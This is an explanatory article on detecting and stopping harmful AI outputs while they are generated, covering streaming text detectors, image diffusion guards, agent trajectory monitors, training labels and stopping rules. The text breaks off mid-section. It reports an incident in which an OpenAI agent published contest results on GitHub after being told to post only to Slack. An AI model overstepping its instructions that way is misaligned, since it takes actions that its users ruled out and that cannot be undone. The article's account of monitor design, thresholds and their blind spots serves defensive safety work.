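# Stopping or Steering AI Outputs Before They Are Finished

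## Unfinished outputs and the ways to intervene in them

AI services usually check for harm at one of two points: when the user's request comes in, or when the model has finished its work. Early intervention happens in between. A program inspects a text, an image or an agent's run while the model is still producing it, and can stop or redirect it before it is complete. (An agent is a model that acts through software, for instance by running commands, as well as writing replies.)

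Suppose someone asks a chatbot how toxic a common pesticide is to people. The question and the first few paragraphs of the answer are harmless, but the answer then starts describing how to synthesise the compound. A filter that reads only the question cannot catch this. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses this case to explain why a service also needs a detector, meaning a model or rule that scores outputs for harm.

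A detector that reads only finished answers can catch the synthesis route, but only after the model has written all of it. Chatbots normally stream, which means they display each word as the model produces it. The service can hold the text back until the detector has checked it, which makes the user wait for the whole answer, or keep streaming and show the user the synthesis route before the check is done. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the interval between display and detection an exposure window. Microsoft warned customers about the same problem in 2023, when it offered a filter that ran alongside the stream. It said the filter's signal would be delayed and some harmful text might already have been displayed.

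Some products have shown text and then withdrawn it. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that when users asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the suppression of the Uyghurs, the app typed out paragraphs about human rights violations, then abruptly replaced them with a stock message. Anyone reading along had already seen the text. DeepSeek did this for political censorship, but the mechanics are the same when a product withdraws text to protect people from dangerous content.

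Streaming moderation, which scores the text as the model writes it, avoids this choice, but the judgement is harder because the detector has less text to work with. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that so far reads "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The rest could be a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

### How text, images and agent runs come into being

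A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $P$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text:

$$t_i \sim p(t_i \mid P, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

In ordinary generation, the model doesn't revise earlier tokens, and every token influences the ones after it. The prefix, the text so far, is therefore fixed, but the rest is still undecided. Because the model produces one token at a time, a check can run after each one. The HaloGuard detector scores one token while the chatbot generates the next, so it slows the answer only if scoring a token takes longer than generating one.

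A diffusion model instead refines the whole image at once. It starts with pure random noise, either in the pixels or, in many systems, in a latent, a compressed numerical form that a decoder later turns into pixels. It then repeats an update called a denoising step. At each step, the current state $z$ is a mixture of image and noise in known proportions, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, and a neural network estimates the noise, $\epsilon$. Subtracting the estimate gives a guess at the clean image, $(z - \sigma\epsilon)/\alpha$, and the software moves the state part of the way toward that guess. The last guess is the picture. Halfway through, the whole image is present in rough form, and no part of it is finished.

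The prompt enters through the noise estimate. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the network make the estimate twice from the same noisy state, once with the condition $c$ and once without it, and combined the two:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z, c) = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

The same formula can be written as $\epsilon(z, c) + w\,[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z)]$. The bracketed term is the change the condition makes to the prediction, and the weight $w$ sets how much to exaggerate it. If the network predicts 0.6 at one point in the image with the condition and 0.5 without it, a weight of 3 gives a combined value of 0.9. A weight of zero leaves the conditional prediction unchanged. Larger weights give images that fit the condition more closely and vary less. One network can make both predictions because Ho and Salimans blanked out the condition at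 random during training. Their conditions were class labels, such as a breed of dog; text-to-image generators use the written prompt instead.

Guidance is useful for early detection because the generator already computes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a detector from the difference between them, measured in the network's internal activations. In a 50-step denoising run, the detector takes readings at steps 5, 10 and 15, then decides once whether to finish the image. Stopping saves the remaining 35 steps. But the difference by construction measures the prompt's effect on the image, so it is unclear how much such a detector learns about the picture and how much about the request.

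An agent works in a loop of observations and actions, starting with the task as its first observation. The model writes an action, such as a command or a message to send, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation. This continues until the model reports that it is done or something halts it. The whole sequence is called the trajectory, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose trajectories can run for hours, days or weeks. Since the model writes each action as text, a text detector can check it before the software executes it. After that, deleting the transcript does not restore a deleted file or recall a sent email.

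### One scheme for all three

Despite these differences, the methods share four parts: a partial state (whatever exists so far), a score computed from it, a rule that turns the score into a decision, and an action. For example, the detector in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) scores each new token in a text answer for its contribution to harm, counts the tokens that score above a threshold, and ends the answer when the count reaches a preset limit.

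| Output | Partial state | Score | Decision rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Li, Sheng and colleagues) | Prompt and tokens so far | Harmfulness of each new token | Count of harmful tokens reaches a limit | End |
| Image (Li, Wu and colleagues) | Noisy state at steps 5, 10 and 15 | Risk, read from the prompt's effect on activations | One comparison with a threshold after step 15 | End |
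| Agent run (OpenAI) | Whole trajectory so far | Signs that the run is bypassing a constraint | Monitor raises an alarm | Pause and alert the user |

The choice of action is separate from the score. HaloGuard only supplies a signal, and the application built around it can cut the stream, replace the rest of the answer with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. Nearly all the time, the system should simply let the output continue. It can also pause. OpenAI's monitor, for example, suspends the agent's session, and the user can resume it after looking into a false alarm.

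Steering changes the course of generation without ending it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that pushes a language model's internal activations toward safe content. ALTSTEER instead keeps the refusal and shapes it into an explanation with constructive alternatives. Rewinding returns to an earlier state and generates again from there. This is easy for text that nobody has seen yet, because the state is little more than a list of tokens. Rewinding an agent would also require restoring the files and accounts it has changed.

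A detector's score may mean that the prefix is already harmful or that it is likely to become harmful, depending on how developers trained the detector.

### Three meanings of "intent"

People who write about early detection often say that a partial output reveals intent, but they mean different things by it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training chatbots, uses the word to mean what the user wants. OpenAI's later post on agents uses it to mean what a whole trajectory is working toward. Work on text and image detectors is often concerned instead with what the finished output will contain. A detector that is good at identifying one of these may be useless for another.

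A harmful request can get a harmless answer, and a harmless request can get a harmful one. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but the answer may be a refusal or an account of how investigators examine a fire. The pesticide question is an example of a harmless request with a harmful answer. Both combinations appear in the dataset that Li, Sheng and colleagues assembled to train their detector. Of 18,768 answers to harmful prompts, 6,091 were benign, and 160 answers to harmless prompts were harmful. They built the dataset partly with a model stripped of its safety training, so these proportions don't show how often either case occurs in ordinary use.

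In other cases, the text is not enough to determine the user's purpose. A nurse and someone planning to hurt a relative may ask about overdose thresholds in identical words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* therefore shifts the target of training from the user's intent to the safety of the output. That seems right for a great many questions, though the service must still decide how much detail is acceptable for everyone who might be asking.

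A risky image request doesn't always produce an unsafe picture, and this affects what counts as a success. Li, Wu and colleagues want to intercept risky requests even when the picture would have been safe, partly because a failed attack can still spoil the image. By that standard, stopping an innocuous picture can be a correct detection, though a service concerned only with what people see would consider it a mistake.

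The third sense, an agent's goal, differed from the user's purpose in an incident at OpenAI. Staff had an internal model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat tool. The contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model did that too. The user's purpose was legitimate and the published research was not dangerous, but the model was working toward an outcome the user had ruled out. A detector for malicious requests or toxic text would have had nothing to flag. OpenAI notes that each step of such a run can look acceptable on its own, which is why its monitor reads the whole trajectory.

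### Counting the errors

The basic measures of a detector come from four counts. Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard on XSTest-Response, a benchmark of 446 answers, many of them acceptable answers to questions that merely sound dangerous. Their published error rates correspond to roughly these numbers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 73 | 5 | 78 |
| Acceptable answers | 20 | 348 | 368 |

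Recall is the share of harmful answers that the detector flags, 73 of 78 (93.6%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, 73 of 93 (78.5%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low if either one is low. Here it is 85.4%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the detector flags, 20 of 368 (5.4%). The developers tuned the detector's thresholds on their test benchmarks and used its errors on those benchmarks to design more training data, so these figures probably overstate its performance somewhat.

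Precision depends heavily on how common harmful answers are. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, checked 100,000 answers of which 100 were harmful. It would flag about 94 harmful answers and about 5,400 acceptable ones, so its precision would fall below 2%.

A detector can also get a respectable F1 without looking at the answer. In the dataset of Li, Sheng and colleagues, a rule that flags every answer to a harmful prompt and nothing else would have a recall of 98.8%, a precision of 67.5% and an F1 of about 80%. The problem would show up in its false positive rate, which would be 37.5%.

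Deciding early adds two errors that these counts do not show. One is the false stop, in which the detector stops an output that would have been acceptable if finished. On a benchmark, the rest of the answer already exists, so a researcher can check whether a stop was false. In live use, the stop cuts the answer off, and generating the rest afterwards shows only one of the ways it might have continued. This can make it hard for a service to know how many false stops it makes.

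The other is the late stop, which comes after the harm has begun to reach the user but still counts as a success in recall. Kavumba and colleagues separated late stops from timely ones on 813 harmful answers in which the benchmark marks the sentence where harm begins. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. Their largest detector was on time for 92.6% of the answers, was late for 2.5% and missed 4.9%, so its recall of 95.1% includes the late stops. But in 91% of these answers the marked sentence is the first, so a detector could do well on this test by reacting to the request. The test contains few cases like the pesticide answer, where the harm begins several paragraphs in.

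Stopping an agent late can leave effects that nobody can undo. OpenAI quickly closed the submission its model had made on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it and adopted its method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

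## What a text detector is taught to predict from an unfinished answer

A streaming detector has to score every prefix of an answer, but most publicly available safety datasets have only one harmful-or-not label per answer. Whoever trains the detector must therefore decide what score an unfinished answer should get. That decision largely determines whether an early warning reflects the text so far, the text that will probably follow, or the request.

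The simplest approach is to copy the answer's label to all of its prefixes. If the finished answer explains how to make a bomb, every prefix counts as harmful, even the single word "The". Kavumba and colleagues object that harmless answers also begin with words like "I", "The" and "This". In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by training the same detector twice, once with copied labels and once with labels that rise gradually over the course of a harmful answer. The two versions performed similarly on finished answers, with F1 scores of 92.7% and 93.7%. In streaming, where a single flagged prefix is enough to stop an answer, the gradual labels reduced false positives from 137 to 38 but increased missed harmful answers from 10 to 31.

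With copied labels, the detector learns to score a prefix by the share of harmful answers among the training examples that look the same up to that point, because that score minimizes cross-entropy, the usual training loss. At the first word, the detector has little to go on except the prompt. In the dataset of Li, Sheng and colleagues, 67.5% of the answers to harmful prompts were harmful. A detector that knew only that the prompt was harmful would do best to give every such answer a score of 0.675. That is above the common threshold of 0.5, so the detector would stop the answer at the first word because of the prompt.

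*Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, labeling only the last token. A detector trained that way may judge finished answers accurately but miss harm early in an answer, because its training included no labels for unfinished text. To fix this, the paper uses a second model to look for where the harm begins, then adds labels at random positions inside each answer.

### Labelling the point where harm begins

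Finding the onset automatically takes some work. The Qwen team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, explain how they did it for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of detectors from the Chinese company Alibaba. They start with an answer that already has a harmful label and proceed as follows:

1. Cut the answer off after each token and have several language models write continuations from there.
2. Run a detector for finished answers, Qwen3Guard-Gen, on each completed text. The prefix passes to the next step if at least 85% of the completions come out as unsafe or controversial.
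3. Show the prefix alone to a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and tell it to judge the text as it stands, without guessing what comes next.
4. Take the first token at which both tests come out unsafe. That token and all later ones get the answer's original label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

The team chose 85% because it matched human judgements well in pilot experiments. They added the judge because some language models will write harmful text from almost any starting point, so sampled continuations can make a harmless token look dangerous. For example, if an answer so far reads "To build a bomb, first you must" and 19 out of 20 continuations go on to give instructions, the prefix would exceed the 85% threshold. But a judge given only those words should find no instructions in them, so the label would stay "safe". The label therefore describes the text already written, even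 though the procedure samples continuations.

Researchers have tried the same combination on a related problem, finding the first wrong step in a maths solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that labels from sampled continuations alone were noisy, partly because a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. The researchers then kept only the examples where the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error, roughly 40% of 860,000. Training on this smaller set gave much better results at locating errors, but only about as good as training on the judge's labels. Sampling therefore seems to add a lot of computation mainly to confirm what the judge would have found, though this may not hold for safety labels.

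The next requirement is a detector that can produce a score at every token. A detector that writes its verdict out in words would have to do so after each token, and Lenin and colleagues abandoned that design in HaloGuard 2.0 because of the cost. Qwen3Guard-Stream instead adds small classification heads to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model. At each token, that layer produces a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises the conversation so far. The head for answers computes

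$$x = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_1 h), \qquad y = \mathrm{Softmax}(W_2 x)$$

where training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and Softmax turns the result into three probabilities that add up to one: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" is for material that some services would allow and others wouldn't. In strict mode the detector treats it as unsafe, in loose mode as safe. A further output gives the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

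A second head, with its own weights, classifies the user's message. It learns from one label at the end of the message, while the answer head learns from a label at every token. Separating them matters because the first tokens of an answer can be labeled safe even when the request was harmful. The answer head can still learn that harm is more likely after a harmful request, because the summary $h$ includes the prompt.

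The point where harmful content begins is also less definite than a token label suggests. The Qwen team acknowledge that annotators often disagree about the exact token, and had them mark sentences in the test set instead. *SentGuard* (2026) uses a similar unit in training. Its software cuts answers at punctuation marks, including commas, and labels prefixes that end before the harmful passage as safe. The unsafe examples are a few prefixes that end soon after the passage begins, plus the full answer.

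### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues do without an onset. Their detector, StreamGuard, learns a forecast score, which they define as the expected harmfulness of the completed answer:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q}\left[O(x, y_{\le t}, \tilde{y})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix, and $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation. The distribution $q$ determines how likely each continuation is, and $O$ is a judge that scores the completed answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Nobody can list every continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues sample $M$ of them and take the average:

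$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O(x, y_{\le t}, \tilde{y}^{(m)})$$

If four continuations score 0, 1, 1 and 1, the target is their average, 0.75. The continuations are generated and scored before training. In use, the detector estimates the average score from the prefix alone.

A copied label is the same estimate with only one continuation, the one that happens to be in the dataset. The following invented example shows how the three kinds of label differ for a single harmful answer, with 16 sampled continuations per prefix:

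| Answer so far | Harmful continuations | Copied label | Boundary label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 4 of 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "To build a bomb, first you must" | 15 of 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| The same, followed by working instructions | 16 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

For the real targets, Kavumba and colleagues drew four continuations from each of four models and scored the results with a Qwen3Guard detector. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. At the last token, where nothing is left to predict, the target is the dataset's own label.

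Labelling every position in a 400-token answer would take 6,400 continuations at 16 per prefix. This seems unnecessary. When Kavumba and colleagues labelled only about every eighth position, which would cut the total to around 800, average F1 on finished answers stayed at 81.9%.

Averaging the 16 scores matters more. Taking the highest score instead means a prefix is rated dangerous if even one continuation is harmful. This lowered F1 to 79.0% and raised the false positive rate on XSTest-Response from 4.5% to 6.8%. Taking the lowest score reduced the false positive rate slightly, to 4.1%, but F1 was still only 80.9%.

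### Keeping one label for the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the same labels but changed the loss. They work at Anthropic and wanted to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Their detector is a probe that uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of Claude's activations for each token as Claude writes. This sum is the logit $z$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5, +4 gives 0.98 and −4 gives 0.02.

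Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage. Exchange A later turns harmful and has the label 1, while exchange B stays harmless and has the label 0. The probe can't tell them apart during the shared passage, so it must give both the same probability $q$. Cross-entropy charges $-\log q$ in A and $-\log(1-q)$ in B. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1}{2}$$

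The passage ends up at 0.5 although there is nothing harmful in it. As a forecast, 0.5 is correct, since half of the examples that begin this way end badly. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the probe to call the passage harmless, so they gave each position's loss $\ell_t$ a weight that depends on its logit:

$$L = \sum_t w_t \ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. They set it to 1. (They also smoothed the logits over 16 tokens, which the example below leaves out.) Reduce exchange A to two positions, with a logit of −4 for the shared passage and +4 for the harmful part:

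| Part of exchange A | Logit | Loss for label 1 | Weight in a plain average | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared passage | −4 | 4.02 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Harmful part | +4 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.9997 |

The plain average loss is 2.02, nearly all of it from penalizing the detector for scoring the harmless passage as harmless. The weighted loss is about 0.02. With the weights held fixed, weighting reduces the upward pull on the passage's logit from 0.49 to 0.0003. If Exchange B's logits are −4 throughout, it still exerts a larger downward pull of 0.009, so the passage can keep its low score.

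The same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If one of the two positions in exchange B had a logit of +4, it would receive almost all the weight, and the loss would be 4.02 instead of 2.02. This suits streaming, where one false alarm can cut off an acceptable answer.

The example assumes a probe that already separates the two parts. At the start of training, when all the logits are similar, the weights are nearly equal and the loss behaves much like the ordinary one. The probe still has to learn which passages distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones, and one of those passages may be the request. The label covers the whole exchange, so a high score on the user's message fits the label as well as a high score on the answer. Only examples in which a dangerous-looking request gets a harmless answer train the probe not to rely on the request.

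Cunningham and colleagues tested the loss on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, with each detector's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The plain loss without smoothing let the most attacks through. Weighting and smoothing each helped, and using both worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. The combination also beat an alternative that uses the highest score so far as the prediction. That alternative is hard to train because only one token at a time receives a correction. All these tests counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so they are good evidence that the loss works as a defence but don't show that its warnings come early.

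He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that a few high-scoring tokens could dominate the loss, and the probe then flagged harmless discussions for their technical vocabulary. Adding harmless biology texts to the training data had not fixed this. They replaced the softmax weighting with an average over the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one alarming term counts for less, and penalised isolated spikes in score in harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall improved by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. The improvement was slight on general high-stakes conversations outside biology and chemistry.

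The gradual labels of Wei and colleagues also come from whole-answer labels. In the first pass through the data, every prefix of a harmful answer gets the label 1. Each later pass uses the detector's scores from the previous pass and treats the places where the score rose most as the likely onset of harm. In the second pass, the target is halfway between 1 and the share of the total rise that has happened so far, so a prefix that comes after a tenth of the rise gets 0.55. By the fourth pass, the target is the share alone, and a tenth of the rise would give 0.1. This method needs no sampling and no judge, but it relies on the detector's scores rising in roughly the right places to begin with. If the request makes the score high from the first word, there is little rise to learn from.

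### What the methods need and how they compare

| Detector | What the training target describes | Extra work to make the labels | What it needs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Whether the text is harmful yet | Sampled continuations and a judge | Text, split into Qwen3's tokens |
| StreamGuard | How harmful the finished answer will probably be | Sampled continuations | Text |
| Cunningham and colleagues' probe | Whether the exchange as a whole is harmful | None | Activations of the model it protects |

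Boundary labels and forecasts both require a great deal of sampling, so it isn't obvious that forecasting takes less computation. Its practical advantage is that the targets belong to stretches of text, so they can be reused with any tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Kavumba and colleagues made their targets with Llama's tokenizer and used them to train Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. It reached an F1 of 81.3%, compared with 80.2% for the Llama model of the same size. Qwen tells developers who use Qwen3Guard-Stream to convert text from other models into Qwen3's tokens first.

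Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate detector with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. But using the probe requires access to the protected model's activations, and each new model needs a new probe. The weighted loss doesn't have these limitations and should work with any detector that produces a logit at each token.

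On six benchmarks of harmful and acceptable answers, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard, trained on forecasts, had an average F1 of 81.9%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size, trained on boundary labels, had 80.4%. It is hard to say how much of this small lead comes from forecasting, because the detectors have different base models and training data, and about half of the gain comes from a single benchmark, SafeRLHF. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter detector also scored higher than its 8-billion-parameter one, at 81.0%. A fairer comparison is between the two versions built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, where the one trained on forecasts scored 79.4% and the one trained on boundary labels scored 78.8%.

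These averages count late stops as successes. They show that a detector trained on forecasts can be competent, but timing tests are needed to show whether its warnings come earlier.

### How far to trust a forecast

A forecast depends on which model writes the rest of the answer. Suppose a cautious model turns three out of four continuations of a prefix into refusals, while a model without safety training writes four harmful ones. The same prefix then has a forecast score of 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second, and both are correct. A service needs the score for the model it runs, but StreamGuard learns an average over four models that may behave quite differently.

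Kavumba and colleagues warn against generators that refuse too readily or make every opening look risky. In their tests, the choice of generator affected the detector's performance. With continuations from the small Llama model alone, average F1 was 80.9% and the false positive rate on XSTest-Response was 5.2%. With the small Qwen2.5 model alone, F1 was 80.4%, which erased the entire lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream. A mixture of generators makes sense when the detector has to work with many models, but a service that protects only one model would probably do better to sample continuations from that model.

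Before the first token of an answer, the forecast $V$ depends only on the prompt, because it is the average harm of the answers that these models give to that prompt. As the prefix grows, the answer contributes more. A high score early on may reflect only what a check of the prompt would have found, so one would have to compare the score with its value at the start to see what the answer itself has added.

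StreamGuard's training data probably strengthens this tendency. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because all the harmful answers in their data followed such prompts. Every harmless prompt in that data got a harmless answer, so the detector would not learn from it to expect the pesticide answer, in which an innocent question about toxicity leads to a synthesis route.

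A detector that forecasts harm can stop an answer that has said nothing harmful. If a forecast score of 0.75 is accurate, one in four of the answers stopped at that score would have been acceptable. At StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5, as many as half of the answers that only just reach the threshold could have been acceptable. Waiting for explicit harm means showing some of it, which is a strong reason to stop early if the next sentence may contain a dangerous instruction. But stopping early also denies some people acceptable answers because those answers begin like harmful ones.

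So far, there is little sign of a large increase in false stops. On XSTest-Response, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard had a false positive rate of 4.5% and the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had 4.6%, or about 17 of the 368 acceptable answers each. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard had a rate of 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for Qwen's 4-billion-parameter detector. A large set of harmless answers to clearly harmful requests would be a harder test, because forecasts are most likely to be wrong in those cases.

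A safety detector could score present harm and future harm separately, which would let a service treat "this is harmful" differently from "this may become harmful". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring a model's reasoning, similarly distinguishes whether the steps so far are correct from whether they are likely to lead to a correct solution. It cites evidence that the two can be unrelated, and a system called DuaShepherd that improved its results by predicting them separately.

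Forecasts can also prevent wrongful stops. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a detector that reacts to the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing one. When their streaming detector flags a token, a second version of it writes a short prediction of what is coming, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o writing the answers, the system wrongly blocked 7.2% on average, compared with 28.7% without the second verdict. Adding the second verdict raised the share of jailbreaks that succeeded only from 12.0% to 12.5%. Since Wang and colleagues removed the prediction and the reasoning together, some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning rather than the prediction.

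## Turning a running score into a decision to stop

A streaming detector produces a score for every token, often a thousand or more in one answer, and the service has to turn these scores into a single decision. The simplest rule is to stop the answer at the first score above a threshold, which Wei and colleagues set at 0.5. In one of their examples, an answer gives ten suggestions that amount to ridicule but are worded reassuringly. The score rises as the suggestions accumulate and passes 0.5 at token 105 of 236. By then the user has seen four suggestions, and the service withholds the other six.

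The same detector's score never rose above 0.0036 on a harmless answer of 424 tokens. Almost any rule would work with scores that clear, but detectors make occasional mistakes, and under this rule a single mistakenly high score ends the answer. Benchmarks are equally strict. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming detectors, counts an answer as unsafe if the detector triggers at any time.

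### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and each error is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

A detector that is right on 99.99% of tokens would wrongly stop about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers and 39% of 5,000-token answers. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same point about detectors for hallucinations, which are claims a model has made up. The answers in that study averaged about 120 tokens, and keeping false alarms to 1% of them would require an error rate of about one token in 10,000. Answers of 1,000 tokens would require about one in 100,000.

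Real errors are not independent. The scores of two neighbouring tokens come from almost the same text, and Itkin measured a correlation of 0.94 between them. Wrong flags therefore tend to come in runs. The table shows what this does to 1,000-token answers when the detector still flags one harmless token in 10,000:

| How the wrong flags are distributed | Answers with at least one | Answers with two in a row |
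|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| In runs of 10 tokens on average | 1% | 0.9% |
| Over entire answers | 0.01% | 0.01% |

When a detector's errors come in runs, it wrongly stops fewer answers than when they are independent, but the remaining errors are harder to remove. Waiting for a second flag eliminates nearly all independent errors but only a tenth of those that come in runs.

Some errors persist from one token to the next because they come from the request. Lenin and colleagues found that 37.4% of the false positives from an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 occurred within the first three tokens of the answer, whereas independent errors would be spread over its whole length. If a dangerous-sounding question has already raised the score, waiting a few more tokens will help only if the answer lowers it again.

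A service can avoid modelling these correlations by counting answers instead of tokens when it sets the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a method called conformal risk control. In terms of harm scores, it runs the detector on $n$ acceptable answers and counts the number $k$ in which any score crosses a candidate threshold. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

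$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of acceptable answers that the service is willing to stop. With 999 answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may produce up to nine false alarms. A limit of 0.05% would take at least 1,999 answers without a single false alarm. The same approach works for images, with harmless pictures in place of acceptable answers.

The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only if future answers resemble the ones in the set. If users start asking for much longer answers, the service has to calibrate again.

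### Asking for more than one high score

Most streaming detectors use a rule that a single moderately high score cannot trigger:

| Detector | Stops the answer when | Fewest tokens it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial | 2 |
| Streaming Content Monitor | $k$ tokens anywhere in the answer are harmful | $k$ |
| HaloGuard 2.0, English | One score reaches 0.975, or two in a row reach 0.70 | 1 |
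| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual | Three scores in a row reach 0.675 | 3 |

The Qwen team call their rule debouncing, a term from electronics for ignoring the brief flicker of a switch as it closes. The rule delays the decision by one token and removes isolated spikes in the score.

Li, Sheng and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, a detector whose flags don't have to be adjacent. They tested values of $k$ up to 10. As $k$ grew, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small $k$ for children's products, where a miss is worse than an interruption, and a larger one for customer service.

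If the count of flagged tokens never goes down, a long harmless answer is more likely to be stopped than a short one. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one token in 1,000, independently, and the limit is five flags. About 0.4% of harmless 1,000-token answers would reach the limit, compared with 56% of harmless 5,000-token answers. A limit that suits short answers could therefore cut off many long ones, unless the limit rises with the length of the answer or old flags expire.

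Rules that wait for much evidence also miss very short harmful answers. If someone asks which of two poisons is harder to detect, a one-word answer is enough to do harm, but a rule that needs ten high scores will never flag it. Lenin and colleagues point out that this failure barely affects average F1, because most test sets contain few such answers. They therefore considered only rules that could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Of the two thresholds they chose, the high one catches short, blatant replies and the lower one catches answers that drift into harm. Their multilingual detector doesn't meet this standard because it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

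The thresholds had been tuned on the test benchmarks, so they were also picked on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. The average F1 fell only from 83.6% to 83.3%.

A monitor can smooth its score with a moving average before comparing it with a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues averaged their probe's logits over 16 tokens during training, alongside the weighted loss. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of +4, the average is −3.5, a probability of about 3%, so a single spike has almost no effect. But when the text turns harmful and the logits jump from −4 to +4 and stay there, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero.

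In use, they replaced this with an exponential moving average:

$$m_t = (1-a)\,m_{t-1} + a\,z_t$$

Each new logit $z_t$ gets the weight $a$, and the influence of older ones fades. The system stores only the last value of the average, $m$, whereas a 16-token window would require it to keep the recent scores. If the average begins with the user's message, the request's score carries over into the first tokens of the answer, and a short answer may end before its own scores have much effect on the average.

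### Wald's test and Page's CUSUM

Statisticians have studied this kind of decision since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in manufacturing. The test weighs each observation $x$ by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other:

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Here $f_1$ is the probability of the observation if the text is harmful and $f_0$ its probability if the text is harmless. The test adds up these values. It declares the text harmful if the sum reaches an upper limit, declares it harmless if the sum reaches a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. If the test may wrongly stop a share $\alpha$ of harmless texts and miss a share $\beta$ of harmful ones, the limits are approximately

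$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

For $\alpha$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 5%, they are 4.55 and −2.99.

Wald's test assumes that all the observations come from the same source, so the text is either harmful throughout or harmless throughout. That is a poor description of the pesticide answer, which turns harmful partway through. E. S. Page published a method for changes of this kind in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It uses the same values but never lets the total fall below zero:

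$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

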